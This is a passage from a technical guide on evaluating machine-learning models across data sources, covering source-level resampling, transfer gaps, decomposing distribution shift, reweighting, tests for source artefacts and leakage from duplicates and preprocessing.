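4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

Resampling individual items from the pool measures a narrower kind of uncertainty, because every resampled dataset contains almost the same mixture of sources. With 1,000 items from each of the three sources above, the interval would be only about ±1.4 points. Hinduja and colleagues resampled people within each left-out dataset, which is right for checking whether a drop in that dataset could be due to the particular people recorded there, but does not account for the choice of dataset.

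Repeated training runs don't count as extra sources either. Zaveri trained each selected model with five random seeds on each of 14 targets, but resampled the 14 targets rather than treating the results as 70 independent observations. Liu and colleagues resampled their 360 runs individually, although the runs covered only eight test sources, with 45 runs each. Their intervals are therefore probably too narrow for predicting results on a ninth source.

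Resampling by source is also unreliable when there are very few sources. With errors of 15, 20 and 25 per cent, one draw in 27 (3.7 per cent) picks the 15 per cent source three times, and another one in 27 picks the 25 per cent source three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5 per cent cut off at each end, so the "95 per cent" interval runs from the lowest error to the highest. If errors are symmetrically distributed across sources, such an interval from three sources contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time. The t interval of ±12 points is safer, and the three separate errors should be reported alongside it.

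Significance tests have a similar limit. A sign-flip test compares two models by calculating how often a difference at least as large would arise if each source were equally likely to favour either model. Five sources give only 32 combinations of signs, so even if one model wins on all five, the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, however many items each source contains.

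## Separating a difficult test source from a failure to transfer

Measuring a rise in error between sources precisely does not identify its cause. A model trained on source A may make more mistakes on source B because what it learned does not apply there, or because B contains harder items or noisier labels, in which case a model trained on B would also do badly. For example, biodegradability models reached a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent on REACH chemicals. Without a comparable model trained on REACH chemicals, this figure does not show how much of the error better training data could remove.

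### Testing on the same items after different training

The usual way to measure the effect of a new source is to compare the error on B with the error on held-out items from A. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, favours keeping B's test items fixed and changing the training data, because the usual comparison also changes the test items. A team trains one model on items from B and another on the same number of items from A, then tests both on the same held-out items from B.

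Let R(A→B) be the error after training on A and testing on B. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

R(A→B) − R(A→A) = [R(A→B) − R(B→B)] + [R(B→B) − R(A→A)].

The first bracket is the transfer gap, the extra error on B from training on A. The second is the difference in difficulty between the sources, which can be negative if B is easier.

The two training sets have to be the same size. If A supplies 2,000 training items and B only 200, the model trained on B will do badly for lack of data, and the transfer gap will look too small.

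In a *WILDS* task, a network trained to find wheat heads in European field photographs had an accuracy of 77.1 per cent on new images from the same European sessions and 51.2 per cent on images from North America and Australia. There were too few overseas images to train a network on those alone, so the researchers moved half of each overseas session into the training set, removed an equal number of European images, and tested on the remaining overseas images. Accuracy on these was 63.3 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent for the network trained only on European images. The difference in training data therefore accounts for about 14 of the 27 points between 77.1 and 49.6, and the rest probably reflects harder photographs. The true transfer gap may be larger, because about three-quarters of the mixed training set was still European.

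How much of the error came from unfamiliar images, rather than difficult ones, varied between sessions. The European network scored similarly on one session in Kansas (48.9 per cent) and one in Queensland (46.5 per cent). With overseas images in training, the scores rose to 73.3 and 58.6 per cent. The Kansas photographs had mostly been unfamiliar to the network, while the Queensland ones were also difficult, although these figures rest on only 48 and 21 test images.

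The usual comparison can also make the transfer gap look too small. On microscope images of cells from different experiments, accuracy was 35.9 per cent on familiar experiments and 29.9 per cent on new ones, a gap of 6 points. With the test images held fixed, the gap was 9.9 points. The new experiments happened to contain more of the cell type that the network classified more accurately.

### Two sources with the same error

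Suppose a model trained on 300 items from A has an error of 0.08 on A and 0.20 on B. The team then trains the same kind of model on 300 items from B and tests it on the same B items used to test the first model.

If the new model's error is 0.19, the transfer gap is only 0.01, and the other 0.11 of the rise comes from B's difficulty. Replacing A's training items with B's would hardly help, so the team would do better to look for noisy labels or an unrecorded property of the items that affects the label.

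If the new model's error is 0.10, the transfer gap is 0.10 and the difference in difficulty is 0.02. B is then only slightly harder for a model trained on B than A is for a model trained on A, so the original model failed on B because of what it learned from A or what A lacked.

Both interpretations depend on the size of the test set. Suppose it has 400 items and, in the first case, the A model alone is wrong on 5 per cent of them and the B model alone on 4 per cent. The difference of 1 point has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a transfer gap of 4 points remains plausible. In the second case, if those figures are 13 and 3 per cent, the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. These calculations account only for the choice of test items. A different 300 training items would also have changed the errors, so the team should repeat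 the comparison on several random draws of training items.

An error of 0.19 after training on B may reflect the algorithm or the limit of 300 training items, rather than any inherent difficulty in B. To check, the team can train on 100, 200 and 300 of B's items and plot the error. If the error is still falling steeply at 300, more data from B would probably help. If it has levelled off, the remaining error comes from noise, missing information or the algorithm.

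### What training on both sources adds

Training a model on both sources can help explain a transfer gap. The team can train on 150 items from each source, which keeps the training set at 300 items and changes only the mixture, or on all 600, which shows whether adding A's data to B's is worthwhile. The table gives illustrative errors on B for the hard source and for two possible causes of the larger transfer gap.

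| Training data | B is hard | A lacks some kinds of item found in B | A labels some items differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 300 from A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 150 from each | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 300 from each | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

When A lacks some kinds of item, 150 examples from B supply most of what was missing, and A's data still help with everything else. When the two sources label some items differently, a model trained on both receives contradictory labels for those items. In the last column, the disputed items make up 10 per cent of B. The model trained on B gets them right, the one trained on A gets them wrong, and one trained on equal numbers from each gets about half of them right. Adding more data in the same proportions does not resolve the contradiction.

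However, a good result from pooled training does not show that the sources' labels agree. A flexible model may identify each item's source and apply that source's labelling rule. Its error on B could then be 0.10 even if the labels contradict each other, but its training would not establish which rule to use for a third source.

### Same, other and all

Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a general procedure called SOAK in *Same/Other/All K-Fold Cross-Validation*. The data subsets it compares can be sources, years or regions.

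1. Divide the items in every subset at random into K folds.
2. Choose one subset and one fold. The items in both form the test set.
3. Train three models, all without the chosen fold. "Same" uses the rest of the chosen subset, "other" uses the remaining subsets, and "all" uses both.
4. Measure the error of each model on the test set.
5. Repeat for every fold and every subset.

With S subsets, this takes 3 × S × K training runs and gives K test errors per subset for each kind of model. Because the three models in a round share a test set, Hocking and colleagues subtract the "same" error from the "other" error in each fold and apply a paired t-test with K − 1 degrees of freedom to the differences. They repeat this test for "all" and "same".

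They ran SOAK with ten folds and a penalised linear model on 20 classification datasets. In ten of them, training on all the subsets never increased the average error compared with training on the same subset. In the other ten, it never reduced the error. The second group included five of the six datasets they had divided by place or time, among them sonar images of four rivers and satellite images of four forest fires.

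Eleven of the datasets were standard benchmarks with official training and test sets. SOAK treated each set as a subset and found similar patterns across the two in nine of the datasets. One of the two exceptions was a collection of spoken vowels, whose creators had put different speakers in the training and test sets. Its official test error therefore estimates error for new speakers, as Bledsoe's did for new writers, whereas a random split would estimate error for speakers already in the training set.

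The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm. MNIST and EMNIST both contain handwritten digits, but EMNIST's are scaled to fill more of the frame. After Hocking and colleagues turned the EMNIST digits upright, training the linear model on the other collection instead of the one it was tested on still raised its error by 37 to 39 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Its error on MNIST was 1.2 per cent after training on MNIST and 7.0 per cent after training on EMNIST. Training on both gave a slightly lower error than training on MNIST alone (p = 0.017).

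Each digit collection had 70,000 images, so the "same" and "other" networks trained on equal amounts of data. The "all" network had twice as many images, which may explain its small advantage. Sizes differ more in most applications. *Newer resamplers*, the R Project's guide to the software, gives an example in which the "same", "other" and "all" models for the smallest subset train on 200, 1,200 and 1,400 items. Hocking and colleagues leave a thorough study of size-matched training to future work, but the software can already match sizes. According to the R Project documentation, setting the "sizes" parameter to 0 reduces the larger training sets to the sizes of the "same" and "other" sets.

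The p-values also need some caution. The ten training sets overlap heavily, so the ten differences are not independent and the t-test will tend to produce significant results too often. Hocking and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to the subsets they had. Even if two hospitals prove similar, a third may differ, and leave-source-out cross-validation is still needed to estimate the error there.

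### Telling overfitting from a change of source

Some of the rise in error on B may come from overfitting, which also raises error on new items from A. A team can detect this with a second validation set, drawn at random from A and used neither for training nor for choosing settings. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) uses such a set to distinguish overfitting from what he calls data mismatch.

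The team can now compare three errors. Ng calls the extra set the "training dev set", and assumes that the ordinary validation and test sets come from the population the model is meant for. An online lecture, *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions*, gives an example with errors of 1 per cent on the training data, 1.5 per cent on the extra set and 10 per cent on the target source. Overfitting accounts for only half a percentage point of the rise, and the other 8.5 points appear when the source changes. If the error on the extra set were 9 per cent instead, nearly all of the rise would come from overfitting, and the team should try a simpler model or more data from A.

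The lecture calls the 8.5-point jump a data mismatch problem. That is correct if it means only that the two sources differ, but a model trained on the target source might also have an error near 10 per cent. The second validation set cannot rule this out because all its items come from A, so the team also needs R(B→B).

The extra set is useful only if it stays separate from training. If the team uses it for early stopping, or leaves near-copies of training items in it, some overfitting will look like a source difference.

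### Dividing the gap into inputs and labels

A model can fail to transfer to B because B contains different items or because similar items have different labels there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each cause contributes to the rise in a fixed model's error.

Let r_A(x) be the model's average loss on items with input x when the labels come from source A, and r_B(x) the same for source B. Let S be a mixture of inputs that are reasonably common in both sources. E_A, E_B and E_S are averages over the inputs in A, B and S. The gap is then

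R_B(f) − R_A(f) = {E_S[r_A(x)] − E_A[r_A(x)]} + E_S[r_B(x) − r_A(x)] + {E_B[r_B(x)] − E_S[r_B(x)]}.

This is an identity because E_S[r_A(x)] and E_S[r_B(x)] each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so they cancel. The middle term is the label part, which compares the two sources' labels on the same mixture of inputs. The outer terms are the input parts. One measures the change from A's inputs to the shared inputs, and the other measures the change from the shared inputs to B's.

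Suppose a team tests a model on three kinds of chemical, one of which never occurs in A:

| Kind of chemical | Share of A | Share of B | Share of S | Error with A's labels | Error with B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Complicated | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| New | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 40% |

The model's error is 9 per cent on A and 23 per cent on B. On the shared mixture, it is 10 per cent with A's labels and 15 per cent with B's. Of the 14-point gap, 1 point is due to the shared chemicals being somewhat harder than A's, 5 points to the labels, and 8 points to the new chemicals in B.

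Cai and colleagues define the shared mixture by giving each input x a weight proportional to a(x)b(x)/(a(x) + b(x)), where a(x) and b(x) are how common x is in A and B. These frequencies are unknown in real data, so the researchers train a second classifier to predict an item's source from its inputs alone. The classifier gives each item a probability π of coming from B, adjusted for unequal numbers of items in the two sources. Items from A then get a weight of π, and items from B get 1 − π. In the example, π is 1/3 for simple chemicals, 1/2 for complicated ones and 1 for new ones, and these weights turn both sources into the half-and-half mixture in the table.

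The method needs overlap because r_A(x) does not exist for inputs that never occur in A. The table has no error under A's labels for the new chemicals, so the team cannot calculate how much of the 40 per cent comes from a difference in labelling, and the method assigns all of it to the input part. If the sources share no inputs, as when every image has its hospital's lettering in the corner, the decomposition is not valid. Cai and colleagues allow the team to use selected features instead of the full input, which could leave out the lettering, but the result then depends on which features the team chooses.

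The method was tested on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Each shift was set up for the test, so the right answer was known. The middle columns show the loss in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training data and target | From A's inputs to shared ones | Labels | From shared inputs to B's | Remedy | Target accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
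| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as an input | 61%, 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69%, 80% |

In the first row, Cai and colleagues had withheld education from the model. Marylanders tend to be more educated, so people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job, even though employment was recorded the same way in Maryland. A large label part can therefore come from a missing input as well as from a different protocol. Telling these apart requires knowing how the data were collected.

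The size of the terms does not determine the remedy either. In both of the last two rows, the largest term is the move from shared inputs to B's inputs, but reweighting was an option only in the last row because its training data contained some older people. Reweighting produced an improvement of 11 points, which is larger than the total drop of about 7.5, so the new weights must have done more than reverse the shift.

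Reducing one part of the gap can increase another. Using satellite images from different years, Cai and colleagues examined a network trained to make features from the two periods hard to tell apart. The two input parts together were 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 for an ordinary network, but the label part was 5.3 points instead of zero, so the total gap barely changed.

The method works for any measure that averages a loss over items, so it does not work for F1. For balanced error, a team can decompose the errors on positives and negatives separately. The method compares only two sources at a time.

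### Items that both sources measured

If some items have a label from each source, a team can measure how often the labels disagree without estimating which inputs are similar. Suppose laboratories A and B both tested the same 200 chemicals and disagree on 20. The disagreement rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 15.

To find the effect on a model, the team trains it on A's other chemicals and scores its predictions for these 200 against each laboratory's labels. The two scores can differ only on the disputed chemicals. If the model agrees with A on 15 of them and with B on 5, its error is (15 − 5)/200 = 5 percentage points higher under B's labels. The inputs are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the labels. Its standard error is 2.2 points, which shows why a few dozen shared items are rarely enough. The shared items must stay out of training, because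 a model that had learned A's labels for them would agree with A too often.

Some of the disagreement may be random. If each laboratory contradicts itself on a share w of repeated tests, and their noise-free labels differ on a share c of items, they will disagree on a share w + c(1 − 2w) of items. With w = 6 per cent and a total disagreement of 10 per cent, c is about 4.5 per cent. Less than half of the disagreement then reflects a consistent difference between the protocols, and the rest would have occurred even if laboratory A had run both sets of tests.

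Items that appear in both sources are seldom a random sample of either, and copied records can exaggerate the agreement between them. A team that can still order measurements should send a random sample of A's items to B's laboratory. The same approach works for human labelling. *WILDS* describes wildlife photographs taken in bursts, where some ecologists assigned one species to the whole burst and others labelled each frame separately. Asking both groups to label the same few hundred bursts would measure how much this difference in labelling matters.

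### Reweighting the training data

If the label part is small and the sources overlap, a team may be able to adapt A's training data to B without any labels from B. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training item by w(x) = b(x)/a(x), so that items common in B but rare in A count for more. Averaging the weighted loss over A gives

Σ a(x) × [b(x)/a(x)] × r(x) = Σ b(x) × r(x),

which is the average loss over B. This holds only if every input in B also occurs in A, and if r(x) is the same in both sources. If B's laboratory labels items differently, weighting produces a model that predicts A's labels for B's items.

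The source classifier can also be used to calculate these weights, since b(x)/a(x) equals π/(1 − π) when the sources contribute equal numbers of examples. These weights have no upper limit, unlike those for the shared mixture, which never exceed 1.

That causes trouble when few training items resemble B. Suppose A has 1,000 training items and half of B's are of a complicated kind. If 200 of A's items are of that kind, each gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.625. A common measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size,

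(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is 640 here. If A has only ten complicated items, each gets a weight of 50 and the effective sample size falls to about 40. Each of the ten then contributes 5 per cent of the total loss, so a single wrong label among them could noticeably change the model. Capping the weights makes the result more stable, but moves the training data back towards A's mixture. If A has no complicated items, no weights can help, and the team has to collect some.

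Weights also have little effect on a network that can fit every training item perfectly, because multiplying a loss of zero changes nothing. *WILDS* notes that reweighting methods need a training loss above zero, and uses early stopping for this reason.

### When the second source is too small to train on

With 100 labelled items from B, five-fold cross-validation leaves 80 for training in each round. A team can compare a model trained on 80 items from A with one trained on 80 from B, but both may perform so badly that the team can infer little from the difference about a model trained on all of A. The team will often learn more by training on all of A's data plus 0, 20, 40 and then 80 items from B, always testing on the held-out fold of B. If the error falls quickly, A's data lacked something that B's can supply. If it stays level, B may be hard, or the added items may have been too few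 to have much influence among thousands from A. Giving B's items more weight in training would help to distinguish these two explanations.

A simple model needs much less data. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) uses two benchmarks to interpret a model's c-statistic on new patients. The refitted benchmark re-estimates the model's coefficients from the new patients' outcomes. The model-based benchmark needs only the patients' inputs. The model predicts a probability for each patient, and a computer draws a random outcome with that probability. The average c-statistic on these artificial outcomes, over at least 100 repetitions, is what the model would score on those patients if its probabilities were correct.

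They applied both to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, pupil reactions and a score for movement. It had a c-statistic of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its training data and 0.68 in two other studies, called SLIN and SKB. In SLIN, the model-based benchmark was 0.69 and refitting gave 0.68. The patients there were more alike and therefore harder to rank, and new coefficients would not have helped. In SKB, the patients were more varied, so a correct model should have scored 0.75, and refitting raised the score to 0.72. The same drop of 0.03 came mostly from the patients in SLIN and from the model in SKB. (Refitting and testing on the same patients flatters the refitted model slightly, though less so with only three predictors.)

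An unchanged score can also conceal a failure to transfer. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the median c-statistic was 0.92 in both the old and new populations, although the predictor had a weaker effect in the new one. The new patients were more varied and easier to rank, which offset the predictor's weaker effect. Comparing the score with the model-based benchmark of 0.96 revealed the failure. A permutation test designed to detect differences between populations did so in at most 3 per cent of the simulated datasets.

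The model-based benchmark assumes that the predicted probabilities would be right if the model transferred. An overfitted model tends to give probabilities too close to 0 and 1, which makes the benchmark too high and a transfer failure look worse than it is. Checking calibration on held-out items from A first helps detect this problem.

The same idea works for plain classification error. If a model is well calibrated, its expected error on B is one minus its average confidence there. Suppose the measured error on B is 0.20. An expected error of 0.18 would suggest that B has many borderline items, whereas an expected error of 0.09 would mean that the model is overconfident on B. Only the measured error requires labels from B, so even 100 labelled items give a rough answer, with a standard error of 0.04.

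Weighting can also make the test patients more comparable without training a new model. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose weights based on the probability that a patient belongs to each sample, to separate differences between patients from a failure of the model's coefficients to generalise. The effective sample size matters here too when B is small. If most of the weight falls on five of the 100 patients, the standardised score mostly describes those five.

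## Testing for source artefacts and trying to remove them

Measuring a transfer gap does not show which features of the data caused it. Teams can test for source artefacts directly with a few checks that take little effort, most of which work with a few hundred labels and need no new source. The results are easy to overinterpret, because a model may not rely on source differences even when another classifier can easily detect them.

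### Predicting the source from the inputs

The most common check is to train a classifier to name each item's source:

1. Replace each item's label with the name of its source.
2. Train the same kind of model on the same inputs as in the real task, and measure its balanced accuracy by cross-validation.
3. Shuffle the source names at random and repeat step 2. Do this 99 times.
4. Compare the real result with the shuffled ones. If it beats all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

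The shuffled runs show how well a classifier can do by luck. With 100 items from each of two sources, luck alone can easily produce 55 per cent accuracy.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. It was right for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and 45.4 per cent for human volunteers. As a control, they drew three pseudo-datasets at random from a single collection. A network could reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising their labels, but it scored only about 33 per cent on new images.

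The check does not show which clue the classifier uses. Liu and He doubted that it was a technical trace such as compression, because accuracy was still 68.4 per cent after they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) concluded instead that classifiers for the same three collections rely strongly on traces of image resolution. This conclusion came from giving the classifiers computer-generated textures with no meaningful content, which should have produced random answers.

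Confounding between source and label can also make the source predictable when there is no artefact. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of patients are positive at hospital A and 10 per cent at hospital B, so a classifier given only each patient's true diagnosis could identify the right hospital 90 per cent of the time. The team should therefore run the check separately on positives and negatives. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical imaging, applies the same idea to a model's internal representation by testing whether an attribute can still be predicted from it after accounting for the label.

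Even within one class, a positive result may only mean that A's patients are older. A negative result from 100 items is also weak evidence, because a larger sample might reveal a difference.

### Recognisable sources that do little harm

Rejecting every model whose output reveals where an image came from would rule out almost all pathology models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that turn tissue images into numerical representations. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), classifiers could predict the medical centre from the representations of nine of them with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

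Measuring how strongly the source shapes the representation is more informative. The 2025 study took each image's 50 nearest neighbours and compared how many shared its cancer type with how many shared its medical centre. Cancer type mattered more in only one model. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that a similar measure closely tracked how much models relied on shortcuts in later tasks.

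In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether networks use the information they encode. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, while also encouraging or discouraging the encoding of the patient's age at 25 different strengths. They then checked whether error rates varied more with age in networks that encoded more age information. The rank correlation was 0.67 when they had made age and disease strongly associated in the training data, 0.22 in the original data, and not significant when they had balanced the ages.

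Some networks trained on the balanced dataset encoded age about as well as some trained on the confounded dataset. The performance of these networks differed by an average of 1.6 per cent per decade of age after balanced training and 47 per cent after confounded training. How well a network encodes age is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses age. The same method could test whether a network uses the source, but Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each dataset, on thousands of images.

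Brown and colleagues also concluded that a shortcut did not explain why a skin model missed acne in older patients, although the model encoded age strongly. That conclusion is less secure, because the correlation was 0.18, not much below the 0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut in the X-ray data.

### Baselines without the relevant content

Another check is to train a model without the information the task is meant to depend on. The model can be given only metadata, such as file size, text length, instrument or test date, as in the file-only classifier for children's X-rays. It can also be given inputs with the relevant content removed, such as X-rays with the lungs blacked out. The team tests these baselines on the same folds as the real model and compares their results with those from always choosing the more common label.

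If a baseline does well, a high pooled score is no longer good evidence that the full model learned the task. But the full model may not have used the same clue as the baseline, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure how much of the full model's accuracy comes from the relevant content. If the baseline is 85 per cent accurate and the full model 90 per cent, the relevant content could still account for the whole 90 per cent.

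Removing content completely is also difficult. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports that networks trained on images with randomly rearranged pixels scored far above chance on all six datasets. But rearranging pixels preserves an image's colours and overall brightness, which can be legitimate evidence. Pneumonia, for instance, makes parts of the lungs look whiter.

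A feature that clearly differs between classes does not always harm performance. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) examined features such as sentiment and style in misinformation datasets. Some differed markedly between true and false items, but detectors did not always do worse in the paper's shortcut tests and occasionally did better.

### Shuffling labels within each source

Shuffling all the task labels destroys every link between inputs and labels. Shuffling them only among items from the same source keeps each source's inputs and class proportions, so a model can still gain from recognising the source. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, turned this into a test:

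1. Split the data into training and test sets.
2. In each set, shuffle the labels among items from the same source.
3. Train the model on the shuffled training labels and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times and average the scores.

They used it on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking, with six age and sex groups in place of sources. The model's AUC was above 0.81, but models trained on labels shuffled within groups still averaged about 0.7. To estimate what the AUC would be without confounding, they used

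corrected AUC = 0.5 + (observed AUC − average shuffled AUC) × s₁/s₂,

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the AUC when labels are shuffled freely and s₂ is the standard deviation when they are shuffled within groups. The result was about 0.66. This correction changes only the estimate, and the model itself remains confounded.

*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) argues that a model can still learn the real signal from labels shuffled this way, so the test can overstate confounding. Suppose the two hospitals' images contain no artefact, only the lung finding from the earlier example, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The finding is then present in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of A's patients. After the labels are shuffled within A, the finding agrees with them 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 69 per cent of the time, and the same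 is true at B. A model that uses only this finding would therefore score 69 per cent instead of 50.

A shuffled score near chance is reassuring, but a high one shows only that differences between the sources, genuine or not, help to predict the label. If each source contains a single class, shuffling changes nothing, so the test is useless.

### Balanced and reversed test sets

A team can check whether a model depends on the link between source and label by testing it on data where that link is absent or reversed. Discarding test items to create such data wastes scarce labels. The team can instead calculate the error for each combination of source and label, then average these errors with weights that remove or reverse the link.

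| Test mixture | Error of a model that uses only the source | Error of a model that uses only the lung finding |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% positive at A, 10% at B | 10% | 20% |
| Balanced: 50% positive at both | 50% | 20% |
| Reversed: 10% positive at A, 90% at B | 90% | 20% |

A large rise in error from the first row to the last is better evidence that the model uses the shortcut than any result from a source classifier, but it is not conclusive, because the rare combinations may be harder for other reasons. For example, the few negative patients at a hospital for the seriously ill may have other lung diseases. The error estimates are also imprecise when a combination has few test items.

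Steady errors across the three mixtures are good evidence that the model does not rely on this link, at least between these sources. The model could still rely on an artefact that both hospitals share.

### Duplicates and relatives on both sides of a split

If a dataset contains two copies of an item and the team assigns items to five folds at random, the copies will land in different folds about 80 per cent of the time. Before splitting, the team should put all inputs into the same format, find exact matches, and then search for near-matches with a similarity measure suited to the data. It can then keep one copy of each item or put all copies in the same fold.

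In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) duplicated 20 per cent of the participants in brain-scan data from young people and measured how much this raised the correlation between predicted and true values. The correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems, which the model could not otherwise predict, by 0.14 for a reasoning test and by only 0.04 for age, which the model already predicted well.

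Having relatives in both the training and test sets had a smaller effect. Even in a dataset made up entirely of twins, splitting twin pairs between the two sets raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.04.

Related items can matter much more for molecules and proteins, and grouped splitting keeps them together. Researchers link every pair of items whose similarity exceeds a threshold, treat each set of linked items as a group, and assign whole groups to training or test. But links can form long chains, and one group may contain most of the dataset. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) address this in *Refnd* by dividing large groups into more tightly linked communities, then removing any training item still linked to a test item.

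They tested the method on 11,059 peptides, short chains of amino acids, with measured potency against the bacterium *E. coli*. They linked peptides that shared more than 50 per cent of their sequence. They compared the method with random splits and with splits based on MMseqs2, an older clustering program that misses some similar pairs. Training sets were the same size for all three methods. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured potency over ten splits.

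| Model | Random split | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

The neural network was clearly better on random splits but no better on Refnd splits, so the choice of split could change which model a team picks. Results within one random split support the explanation that related peptides in the training set caused this difference. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 test peptides with at least 80 per cent identity to a training peptide, and 0.498 for the 231 with no more than 50 per cent identity to any training peptide, which is close to the Refnd result.

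Lavertu and colleagues say the Refnd score is likely to be more realistic, which is true for a laboratory looking for new families of peptide. The score is too pessimistic for a laboratory that makes small changes to known peptides, because it will be predicting close relatives. Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold so that test items are about as far from the training data as the items the model will be used on.

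Reporting accuracy separately for test cases that resemble the training data and those that don't helps users with either kind of case. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* (Goh, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for predicting protein function with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of its test proteins were distant from every training protein, and its accuracy on such proteins was below 50 per cent.

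Leaving out a whole source may not separate relatives, because the same family may appear in two databases. Relatives therefore need to be grouped across all sources.

### Fitting the preprocessing inside each fold

Researchers know that using test labels to choose features inflates a score. In the brain-scan study, this raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preprocessing the whole dataset can bias the estimate in either direction even without using the labels. Many researchers think this is safe. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction, Moscovich and Rosset found that seven had preprocessed all the data first.

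The bias arises because the validation items help to determine the transformation, whereas future items will not. One of their examples is the common practice of merging rare categories. Suppose there are 20 equally likely categories, each with its own average response, and 20 training items. The team holds out one more item, merges every category that appears only once in all 21 items, and predicts zero for the merged group. If the held-out item's category appears once in training, it appears twice in total, so it is not merged and the model predicts correctly. If a future item's category appears only once in the 21 items, that category has been merged and the model predicts zero. With no measurement noise, and average responses drawn with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 0.36 in validation and 0.72 on future items.

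Another example gives the opposite bias, making the validation error too high. If the team keeps the features that vary most across the combined data, it tends to select those on which the validation items have extreme values, and such items are harder to predict. In one simulation with 20 to 25 training items, this bias would have led a team to discard a useful model in favour of always predicting zero. In all the realistic examples studied, the bias disappeared as the number of items grew with everything else fixed, so it is a greater concern in small datasets.

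The remedy is to treat preprocessing as part of training. In each round of cross-validation, the team learns the transformation from the training folds, trains the model on the transformed items, and applies the transformation unchanged to the test fold. This applies to scaling, filling in missing values, merging categories, selecting features, reducing dimensions and harmonising sources. Oversampling also belongs within the training folds, since doing it before the split puts copies of the same item in both the training and test folds. Steps that treat each item separately, such as converting units, can come before the split.

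### Matching and weighting

The simplest remedy for confounding is to make the class proportions equal in every source. With 100 patients from each of the two hospitals, a team can keep ten positives and ten negatives from each, which leaves 40 of the 200. It can instead keep all 200 and give each combination of hospital and label the same total weight, which gives an effective sample size of 72 by the earlier formula. Weighting wastes less data, but the 20 patients in the rare combinations still carry half the total weight.

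Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried both matching and weighting on the Parkinson's data. After matching, models trained on labels shuffled within groups scored about 0.5, so matching had removed the confounding by age and sex. It also left a smaller test set, which made scores much more variable. Weighting only reduced the confounding, probably because the weights came from a model that described the age pattern poorly. With two or three sources, a team can avoid that problem by calculating the weights directly from the number of examples in each combination of source and label.

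Neither method works if a combination of source and label has no examples, as with biodegradable chemicals on the Canadian list. Removing the link between source and label can also reduce accuracy on data where the link persists. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) used another adjustment for source on clinical notes from several institutions. The adjusted model's results were more stable, but it outperformed the unadjusted model only when the shift was towards the source that had been in the minority in training.

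### Harmonising measurements between sources

Soneson's simulations showed that harmonising the whole dataset with a method such as ComBat can leave cross-validation badly biased. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on real data in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, using a version of ComBat. They took 100 patients with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. They also made source and target strongly associated in two other tasks, predicting which sepsis patients would die in hospital and predicting people's ages from brain scans.

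| Harmonisation | Dementia (AUC) | Sepsis (AUC) | Age (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.77 | 6.2 years |
| Whole dataset, using the labels | 0.84 | 0.80 | 3.8 years |
| Training folds only, without labels | 0.64 | 0.57 | 15.9 years |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.1 years |

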